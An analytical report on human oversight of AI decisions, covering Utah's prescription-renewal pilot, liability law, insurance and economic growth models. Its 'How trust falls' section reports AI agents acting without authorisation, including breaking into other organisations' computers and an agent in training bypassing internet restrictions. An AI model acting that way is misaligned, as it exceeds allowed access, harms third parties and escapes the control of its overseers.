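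The state published results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the other 9%. They thought 31% of the cases passed to them had not needed a doctor. Overall, they agreed with the system about 85% of the time. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor reviewed the renewals where the first had wanted more information, and that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

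The 91% agreement between doctors and the system is about the same as doctors' agreement with each other, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for its medical board. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the system had collected, so they could easily have missed a symptom it never asked about. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

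Agreement between doctors and the system is also only an early sign of safety. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic itself analysed the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and rated them minor-to-moderate risk at worst on a published scale.

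Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, possibly because too few patients had signed up, Doctronic was counting 250 decisions for each class of drug, or the state wanted more evidence after being criticised. A shortage of doctors is an unlikely reason because the phase requires so few hours of their time. In April the state's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned about the pilot only after it began, had asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused because doctors were still reviewing every decision, and said the state could change or cancel the programme if it missed its safety benchmarks. The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed they were safe.

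Even in phase three, doctors will still see about a third of all requests if the system keeps passing 28% to them and they check 5–10% of the rest. Having the system escalate fewer cases would save them more time than doing fewer spot checks, but the state says it is in no hurry to reduce escalations.

Utah has since made some agreements that are stricter and others that allow review to be reduced sooner. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's system, which writes new prescriptions for acne creams, needs only 100 patients checked beforehand and 400 afterwards, followed by monthly checks of at least 10%. The creams carry little risk, and a doctor chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce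 human oversight. August AI's system renews prescriptions, like Doctronic's, so the state appears to have become more cautious about reducing oversight based on a patient count.

Written approval also takes officials' time. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. If each needs its own safety plan, reporting and evaluation, the regulator could slow adoption more than the doctors do.

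### When the system changes

A track record is evidence about the system that produced it, and AI companies replace their systems quickly. Anthropic released at least eight versions of its Opus model between May 2025 and September 2026, or about one every ten weeks. Reuters reported the latest in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. A firm that wanted to check 30,000 decisions from each version before the next release would need more than six full-time reviewers. A lender that waited a year to see which loans defaulted would be judging a model that Anthropic had since replaced several times.

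People don't seem to rebuild their trust from scratch with each release. The length of Claude Code's longest unattended turns rose smoothly across releases. It should have dropped at each release if users withdrew their trust from every new model, or jumped if they gave more freedom only when a better one arrived. Users seem to trust the product or the company more than any particular version, which is reasonable if each version is usually at least as good as the last. But an average improvement can hide new mistakes in cases that the old version handled well.

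Doctronic's contract follows the same approach. Its phases depend on the number of patients, and the schedule doesn't return to phase one when the model changes, although Doctronic plans to feed clinical outcomes back into the system's training. Michelle Mello, a health policy researcher at Stanford, has warned that suppliers may be able to change a tool significantly after approval without the scrutiny it first received, TechTarget reports. Phase three would be slow to detect a bad update, because if the update caused mistakes in 1% of renewals, the monthly sample of 50 would include at least one mistake only 39% of the time.

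Medical device law offers a more careful model. The US Food and Drug Administration generally requires a new application when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Once its duties for high-risk systems take effect, the European Union's AI Act will similarly require a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the provider described the change in the first assessment. Both arrangements work better for small updates to a specialised tool than for a new version of a general-purpose model, because neither the user nor the developer can list in advance everything that the new version will do differently.

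Comparing the old and new versions can greatly reduce the time it takes to renew trust. Suppose the old version's track record shows that it fails less than once in 10,000 decisions, and the firm runs both versions on 30,000 cases. If they give different answers in 2% of cases, people need to check only those 600, because where the versions agree, the new one can be wrong only when the old one is. That takes 50 hours, compared with 2,500 to check every case. If the reviewers find no mistakes by the new version among the 600, its failure rate is probably below 2 in 10,000. The method works for yes-or-no decisions such as loans and renewals. It doesn't work when the output is a report or a program, because two versions will almost never write the same one.

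Firms can also place their trust in safeguards that change less often than the model, such as a spending limit or a set of tests, which keep working when a new model arrives. Anthropic's automated check is separate from the agent it supervises, so some of the check's track record carries over to the next agent. But Anthropic keeps improving the check too, and a better agent may find ways around it that the previous one never tried.

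### How trust falls

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withdrew some of the freedom they had given their own AI systems, after disclosing that their agents had acted without authorisation, including by breaking into other organisations' computers. OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published the same month, that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

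OpenAI restarted the largest of its delayed training runs on 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

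A few incidents can reasonably outweigh the enormous number of tasks that the companies' agents had completed without such trouble, because an incident can change people's estimate of what a failure costs. By the rule of three, a first failure by itself raises the number of decisions needed by only about 60%. But if a firm had assumed that the worst mistake would cost $50,000 and then learned that it could cost $5 million, its 30,000 clean decisions would go from being all the evidence it needed to only 1% of it.

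Failures by AI systems may also damage trust more than similar failures by people. One professional whom Yu and Talwalkar interviewed said that people can usually explain a human mistake, for instance by a lack of care, while an algorithm's mistake "is harder to explain". A manager who knows why an employee failed can judge whether it will happen again. Without an explanation, it is sensible for the manager to check all of the system's work for a while, and to doubt every copy of the system at once.

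OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards and then resumed, rather than collecting another long record to rebuild trust. After the September incident, OpenAI said it would restart training only when it was confident in the additional safeguards. Adding safeguards takes weeks instead of the years a new record might take, but a safeguard added after one failure may not stop the next. OpenAI's September incident came 23 days after the company had restarted its largest run.

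## Who answers for a decision made by an AI system

An AI system that makes enough decisions will eventually harm somebody, however good its track record. That person will want compensation and an explanation, and the organisation will want to know whose job it was to prevent the mistake. An AI system can't pay damages, lose a professional licence or go to prison. Organisations therefore usually make a named person responsible for each important decision, even when a machine does the work.

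People take more care when they expect to be blamed for mistakes. A customer whose bank wrongly freezes her account needs to reach somebody who can unfreeze it. Courts and regulators can act only against a party with legal duties, and an AI system has none. In October 2026, Britain's data protection regulator suggested that organisations register each AI agent to an owner. One of the regulator's directors warned that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

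A named person can answer for far more decisions than they could check, but can rarely pay for the damage. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved the records of about five million customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The bank paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million. They also fined its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. His fine was a quarter of 1% of the redress, so its purpose was to make other executives more careful.

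Answering for ten times as many decisions takes no extra hours, but it multiplies the expected loss by ten. Suppose an AI system makes a million decisions a year, gets one in 10,000 wrong, and each mistake costs $5,000. The mistakes cost $500,000 a year, which most managers could not pay from their salaries but a company with $50 million in annual revenue could treat as an ordinary expense. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 1% for a year, the mistakes would cost $50 million, all of the company's revenue. Someone has to be willing to accept that risk and able to cover the loss.

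### Laws that require a person

The strictest general rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*). There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

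A token reviewer does not satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), cites EU guidelines under which the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The reviewer also needs enough time. AEPD gives the example of someone who oversees decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, and would have to read 21 pages a minute. At one page a minute, that person would finish fewer than five reports in an eight-hour day, so the work would require about 21 reviewers.

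Companies also can't avoid the rule by having one firm produce a score and another make the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to lenders, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Breaking the rule can lead to a large fine. The National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* describes a fine on an online platform that deactivated people's accounts without any human assessment when its system detected suspected fraud or low ratings. The investigation followed complaints from 171 people, and the company can still appeal. The article does not name the company, but the case appears to be Uber's €825 million fine, which *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links to Article 22.

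The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether people qualify for credit. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule it and stop them. The rules don't require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There can be exceptions to this requirement in policing and border control.

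One overseer can therefore watch many decisions under Article 14, so the article limits adoption much less than a rule requiring a review of each decision would. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who meets these requirements but has far too many cases might still qualify, because the Act sets no minimum time per case.

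Regulators may also struggle to enforce the standard. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but not that the overseer would press it in time. A better test would be to plant known mistakes and count how many the overseer catches, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

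None of this binds companies yet. The EU had planned to apply most duties for high-risk AI from August 2026, but according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery and lifts.

California's rule is narrower and easier to satisfy. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the "No Robo Bosses Act" on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee so in writing. If the person cannot corroborate the output, the employer may not use it.

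The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer who opens the employee's file discovers that the absences were protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. But the act also lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with the same data the system used. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would find the same absences and confirm the mistake.

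An earlier version of the bill would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to an April 2026 analysis by the California Legislature. The final act does not require one, and it sets no standard for the reviewer's training, time or authority. A weak review could therefore comply, although an employer that used a system must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The act does not define "primarily relies", and the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) expects litigation over the phrase.

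The penalty is $500 per violation. At $60 an hour, a half-hour review costs $30, so even an employer that cared only about the penalty should pay for the review if it had more than a 6% chance of being caught skipping it. Employers covered by California's privacy regulations face a stricter standard. According to the software industry group BSA, a business can offer human appeals instead of an opt-out from automated decisions only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output and has authority to change the decision.

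### Laws that let the machine decide

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation may make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, but it must tell them about the decision and let them challenge it and obtain human intervention. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Inside Privacy (2026) reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

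Reviewing decisions only when applicants ask can save reviewers a lot of time. If a lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and each review takes half an hour, reviewing them all takes 50,000 hours. If 2% of applicants ask for a review, it takes 1,000 hours. However, the people who challenge a decision are those who understand their rights and have time to use them, and nobody challenges a mistake in their own favour. The reviews will therefore miss mistakes that random checks would find.

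The old rule may also have affected how organisations described their systems more than how they used them. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that only 2% of automated decision-making uses in British finance were fully autonomous in 2024. It adds that many organisations call their systems "decision support", because the legal category covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement. Some of those systems surely had careful reviewers, but firms with token reviewers also had good reason to use that label.

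The European Commission also proposed easing Article 22, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that member states discussed a draft that left the change out.

A few medical AI systems are authorised to make certain decisions without a clinician. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. No clinician has to interpret the images. In a trial of 900 patients, the system correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and about 90% of those without it. In 2022 a system called ChestLink received European certification to report on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal.

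Both systems do a narrow job with a known error rate, and they send patients with signs of disease to a specialist. If a system flags a quarter of patients, specialists can serve four times as many as when they read every image, but the system will miss some disease. Regulators accepted this because they could measure how much disease the system missed. Errors are much harder to measure for an agent that does a different job every day.

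### Professional signatures

Many rules that require a person are older than AI and concern a profession or an office.

| Role | What the person signs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company director in Delaware | Decisions of the board | Every director must be a human being |
| Chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company | Financial reports | Both must certify them, and a wilfully false certificate can mean 20 years in prison |
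| Auditor in the EU | The audit report | An approved auditor must sign |
| Licensed engineer in the US | Drawings and calculations | The engineer must have done or directly supervised the work |
| Lawyer in a US federal court | Court filings | A lawyer must sign after a reasonable inquiry |

None of these rules lets a machine be the one who signs, but they differ in how much of the work behind the signature a machine may do. A chief executive certifies once a quarter that the company has adequate controls and that the report contains no false statement they know of, whether the company recorded a million transactions or a billion. An engineer who must supervise the work directly needs more time for each additional bridge. If AI could do the paperwork for both jobs at almost no cost, human attention would limit the number of bridges much sooner than the number of transactions.

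Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and suitable experts. The statute refers to persons, so it is unclear whether directors who rely on a report from an AI agent would have the same protection. A board can avoid the problem by having an officer adopt the agent's report, but this requires one more signature.

Lawyers remain responsible for what they sign. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but expected the lawyers to check its work. California now goes further and prohibits lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without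 a Human* reports that the same package of laws bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Utah, by contrast, made its pilot for renewing prescriptions possible by agreeing not to enforce such rules for a year.

### The moral crumple zone

Holding someone responsible for a decision they approved is fair only if they could have prevented the mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

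One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who spent most flights monitoring the automation, suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, and they stalled the plane. They made serious errors, but Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those errors and gave too little attention to the automation, which had left the pilots with little practice for taking over.

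In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although accident investigators also criticised it for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. The driver neglected a duty she could have performed, so she doesn't fit Elish's idea perfectly. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, watching a machine that almost never needs help, and she alone faced criminal charges.

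A reviewer who silently approves agents' work is in a similar position. If a change later causes a serious failure, the record contains the reviewer's name, but it probably doesn't show that the company's targets left no time to read the change. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He argued that such policies let agencies use faulty algorithms and shift responsibility for the results to front-line staff.

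This makes willing signers scarce. Someone with a 1% chance each year of losing a career worth $2 million should want at least $20,000 a year to take that risk, and more if they are risk-averse. That amount rises with the number of decisions they sign for, even if each signature takes a second. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to end up with a "shrinking, over-leveraged layer of humans" who answer for what machines do.

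Liability can also give the signer the power to insist on time for checking. An engineer who would lose her licence over a bad drawing has a strong reason to refuse to seal it until she has had time to check it, and the firm can't build without her seal. This works when the firm can't easily find someone less careful to sign. A junior reviewer doesn't have this power if a colleague will approve the change in ten seconds.

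### Making the firm pay instead

Some economists and lawyers would hold the firm strictly liable instead of requiring a person to sign off on each decision. The firm would then pay for the harm its AI system causes, even if nobody was careless. The firm chooses the system, the number of reviewers and the time they get, so it is in the best position to prevent mistakes. Strict liability gives it a reason to check decisions only when checking costs less than the harm it prevents. A rule that requires a signature on every decision takes up reviewers' time even when checking costs more.

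Courts can hold a firm responsible for an AI system's decision even if no person approved it. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and awarded him about C$812. It found the airline negligent, although no employee had approved the chatbot's answer, and Moffatt did not have to identify an employee at fault.

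Britain applies this approach in its law on self-driving cars. Under a 2018 act, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. A 2024 act, which the government planned to implement fully in 2027, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes a company answerable instead. This directly remedies the moral crumple zone by moving responsibility to the party that controls the driving.

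The EU has also extended strict liability for defective products to software, including AI, for products sold after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an AI system wrongly refusing someone a loan. Most of the office decisions that human reviewers now check therefore fall outside it.

Strict liability also works badly when the harm exceeds what the firm owns. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets uses an agent that has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 million a year, but the company can lose only its $10 million, so its own expected loss is $10,000 a year. It would not spend $100,000 a year on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would prevent ten times that much in expected harm. Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make firms pay for such rare disasters.

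Money also can't fully replace a named person. A worker wrongly dismissed by an AI system may want the job back rather than money, and may never sue if the loss is small. Managers may take excessive risks if only the company pays for them, which is why regulators fined Abarca as well as his bank. But making one executive accountable for each system and giving people a way to appeal would meet most of these needs, with far fewer human hours than having someone sign off on every decision.

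### Insurance and warranties

Insurance can solve the problem of a company that can't pay for the harm it causes. If the company above had to insure for the full $1 billion, its premium would reflect the whole expected harm of $1 million a year. It would then buy the safeguard, as long as the insurer lowered the premium in return. Catalini and colleagues call insuring and guaranteeing what AI systems do "Liability-as-a-Service".

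In 2025 and 2026, insurers offered some cover of this kind while excluding AI from ordinary policies. Munich Re, a large German insurer, had since 2018 sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 a Canadian company called Armilla began offering a similar policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla tests a system first, and the policy pays if the system's performance later falls, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. Such a policy may pay nothing to a firm whose chatbot makes one disastrous mistake but still gets 95% of its answers right.

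Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals against lawsuits. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Where insurers apply these exclusions to directors' policies, the people who sign for an AI system's decisions lose the insurance that made them willing to sign.

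Insurers are cautious partly because they have little data on losses from AI. By a common actuarial rule, an insurer needs about 1,082 claims to estimate how often claims occur to within 5%, with 90% confidence. Car insurers collect that many quickly. An insurer with 500 AI policies, of which 2% produce a claim each year, would need 108 years. After one year it would have ten claims and its estimate could be wrong by half, and most customers would already have switched to a newer model.

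Even with perfect data on how often claims occur, insurers would face the risk that many come at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim every year. If their mistakes are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. If they all use the same model, and it fails for everyone one year in a hundred, the average is still $100 million, but the insurer pays $10 billion in the bad year. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of losses from a single AI provider's mistake.

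A warranty from the AI supplier avoids the shortage of data, because the supplier sees failures across all its customers. It also signals reliability, since a supplier would lose money by guaranteeing an unreliable product. Several large suppliers, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, have promised to defend business customers whom copyright holders sue over AI output. For other mistakes, software contracts usually cap the supplier's liability at around a year's fees. A supplier that guaranteed every decision would face the same risk as the insurer of losing $10 billion in a single year.

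Insurers can also make human checks a condition of cover. Policies against payment fraud often require staff to call a supplier before changing its bank details. An insurer without loss data on AI agents has good reason to ask for similar checks. If it does, a firm that bought insurance to replace its reviewers would still have to keep some of them.

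## Whether a fixed amount of human attention caps economic growth

If laws, customers or insurers keep requiring human checks, production will need human attention even when AI work costs almost nothing. Whether this stops the economy from growing depends mostly on how well extra AI work can make up for missing attention. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. Depending on the number in the formula that measures how easily one input can replace another, output has a ceiling not far above today's level, a ceiling too high to matter for decades, or no ceiling.

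### The ceiling in the formula

Let $H$ be the amount of human attention, $X$ the amount of AI work and $Y$ the economy's output. A standard way to combine two inputs is

$$Y = \left[a H^r + (1-a) X^r\right]^{1/r}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{1-r},$$

where $s$ is the elasticity of substitution and $a$ is the weight of attention. If both inputs start at 1, output also starts at 1, and in competitive markets $a$ is the share of income that people earn for their attention. An $a$ of 5% describes an economy that spends one dollar in twenty on directing and approving work.

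When $s$ is below 1, $r$ is negative, so $X^r$ shrinks as $X$ grows. With $s = 0.5$, for example, $r$ is −1 and $X^r$ is $1/X$, which a thousandfold increase in AI work reduces to a thousandth. As $X$ grows without limit, the AI term disappears and leaves

$$Y \to \left(a H^r\right)^{1/r} = a^{1/r} H.$$

Output then depends on attention alone. With $a$ at 5% and $r$ at −1, the ceiling is $1/0.05$, or 20 times the starting output. The table shows how much the ceiling changes with $s$.

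| Elasticity $s$ | Output with 10 times the AI work | Output with 1,000 times the AI work | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 8.6 | 435 | 160,000 |
| 1 | 8.9 | 708 | none |

At $s = 1$ the formula becomes $H^a X^{1-a}$, and each doubling of AI work raises output by 93%, however much AI work there already is. The earlier example of a reviewer who can check only ten documents a day is the opposite extreme, $s = 0$, because extra drafting cannot replace a missing check.

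A ceiling can also be so far away that it hardly matters. At $s = 0.25$, the economy reaches half of its ceiling with 40% more AI work. At $s = 0.5$, it needs 19 times the original amount of AI work, and at $s = 0.8$, about 100 million times. If AI work doubled every year, the increase at $s = 0.8$ would take about 27 years, and the economy would then be 80,000 times its original size.

### What economists know about the elasticity

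Economists estimate $s$, the elasticity of substitution, from how firms respond to prices. If the price of AI work halves relative to the price of attention, firms with $s = 0.5$ use about 41% more AI work per hour of attention, so their spending on AI work falls relative to their spending on attention. At $s = 1$, they use twice as much AI work per hour of attention, and relative spending stays the same. So if an input's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, the elasticity is below 1.

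Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between the tasks that make up production at 0.3. They base this on studies of substitution between machines and labour. One study averages many earlier estimates and gets 0.3, while others find values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks because firms also move tasks from people to machines over time, which makes machines and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are. If the economy needs people for tasks that earn 5% of income, and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, output rises to $20^{s/(1-s)}$ times its starting level, where $s$ is the elasticity between tasks. This is the same ceiling as before, and it is about 3.6 at $s = 0.3$.

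A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. Jones and Tonetti point out that an elasticity of substitution below 1 predicts this. The falling share shows that plentiful computing has not so far replaced the things people use it with.

None of this measures human approval. AI systems may substitute for approvers more or less easily than cranes substitute for construction workers. The company that told its engineers to double their output replaced careful review with silent approvals and automated checks, which suggests that firms can sometimes substitute easily. But the number of changes a company merges is a poor measure of their value, and a bank might not be able to replace careful review this way.

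If attention is a tight bottleneck, the people who supply it should earn a rapidly growing share of income as AI work expands. Under the formula, a tenfold increase in AI work would raise attention's share from 5% to 98% at $s = 0.25$, to 34% at $s = 0.5$ and to only 9% at $s = 0.8$. Researchers could test this by tracking the pay of auditors, senior engineers and others who sign off on work. Pay is an imperfect measure because part of it compensates for the risk of blame, but a share that stayed flat while AI work multiplied would be strong evidence against a low ceiling.

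Even a good estimate might not settle where the ceiling is. The formula assumes that $s$ stays the same however much AI work there is, but a firm that can't replace a reviewer this month may redesign its whole process over five years. The ceiling describes an economy with unlimited AI work per hour of attention, which is far from anything economists have observed.

### Three ways to raise the ceiling

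Human attention sets a fixed ceiling on economic growth only if the supply of attention, what people achieve with it, and the decisions that need it all stay the same.

AI can help people make more decisions an hour, for example by summarising a case, running tests or pointing out the unusual parts. If people get through twice as many decisions an hour with the same care, the ceiling doubles at any value of $s$. If their productivity keeps growing, the ceiling rises at the same rate, and output can grow at that rate without bound. At 2% a year, output would double every 35 years. At 0.5% a year, which is how fast Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at tasks that machines don't do, doubling would take about 139 years. Fixed hours of attention would then limit how fast output grows, but not how large it can eventually become.

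The ceiling also rises if the economy stops requiring a person for some decisions. Suppose the share of decisions that need a person falls from 5% to 2.5%. People then have twice as many hours for each remaining decision, which doubles the ceiling. Having half as many bottlenecks multiplies it again, by about 1.3 at $s = 0.25$, 2 at $s = 0.5$ and 16 at $s = 0.8$. Together, the two effects multiply the ceiling by about 2.5, 4 and 32, respectively.

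Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that most growth has come from automating more tasks. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while their machines kept improving at the tasks already automated, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss would still be at least 57%. Better machines for the same tasks soon stop helping, because the remaining tasks hold output back.

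Finally, more people can learn to direct and approve work. Doubling their number doubles the ceiling if the newcomers are as good as the people already doing it. If attention now takes 5% of working hours, moving everybody into it would raise $H$ at most twentyfold, which would lift the ceiling at $s = 0.25$ from 2.7 times the starting output to 54 times. The move would take decades, and many of the newcomers would be worse at judging work than the current ones.

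### How long weak links hold back growth

Jones and Tonetti use the term "weak links" for tasks that limit the whole economy. In their main model, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They consider three long-run possibilities: machines eventually do every task, a small share of tasks always needs people, or the share that needs people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

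If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. If machines eventually do everything, growth accelerates without limit. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include comforting a patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and negotiating a delicate business deal. Apart from the business deal, these have little to do with approving what machines produce.

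How fast this happens depends on how quickly machines improve. In a simulation based on the American business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In a simulation where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and the formulas give infinite income before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, but the model produces it because nothing in the model slows growth once the weak links are gone.

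In the slower simulation, an economy that will always need people for 3% of its tasks is indistinguishable for about 75 years from one that will eventually need them for none. For most of this century, then, economists could not use growth statistics to tell a permanent cap from a long delay. They would have to study the tasks themselves to judge whether people could stop doing them.

These results depend on estimates from ChatGPT's research tool, which Jones and Tonetti asked to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when each became automated. The gap between how fast machines and people improve drives the simulations. If the true rate of automation was half the tool's estimate, that gap could be as small as 0.1 percentage points a year instead of at least 3.6.

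Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI will take over tasks much earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the difference between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. The disagreement over timing could be as important as the one over $s$, because even with an elasticity of 0.3, a weak link stops limiting growth once a machine can replace it.

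### The verification gap in Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

Catalini and colleagues argue that verification is the weak link that will remain. Their model compares two costs for every task. Tasks have a rank $i$ between 0 and 1, from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and the costs are

$$\text{cost to automate} = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad \text{cost to verify} = \frac{w\,t}{E}.$$

$K$ combines computing power and recorded knowledge, and ten times as much $K$ cuts the cost of automating each task by 90%. Verifying a task takes a human expert, and its cost rises with the expert's wage $w$ and with $t$, the time before a mistake would show, and falls with the expert's experience $E$. If an expert earns $100 an hour and has an experience level of 10, verification costs $10 when a mistake would show after an hour and $20,000 when it would take a year, or 2,000 working hours.

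Catalini and colleagues count the whole waiting time as a cost because the verifier stays responsible until the result is known. This probably overstates the cost of slow tasks, since an insurer can bear a risk for a year without paying anyone to work on it full-time.

A firm automates a task if automation costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to verify the task if checking costs less than its budget for verification. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

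| Zone | Cheaper to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Code with thorough tests |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | An AI-run investment fund whose losses would take years to appear |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a leaking pipe |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Building trust between rival governments |

Suppose that AI can do 70% of tasks more cheaply than people, and that people can afford to verify 40% of tasks. The measurability gap is the difference, 30 percentage points. If 35% of all tasks meet both conditions, that 35% is the verifiable share. The runaway risk zone is the other 35% of all tasks, which AI can do more cheaply than people but people can't afford to verify. More computing power increases the number of tasks that AI can do cheaply but makes none of them easier to verify, so the gap widens as AI improves.

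Experience may also decline. People gain it by doing routine work or by practising, and they lose a fraction of it every year. If they lose a tenth each year and spend 40% of their time on routine work, experience settles at $0.4/0.1 = 4$ units. If AI takes over half of that work, experience settles at 2 units, and verification takes twice as much time. People could prevent this by spending another 20% of their time on practice.

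### Whether the verification cap follows from the model

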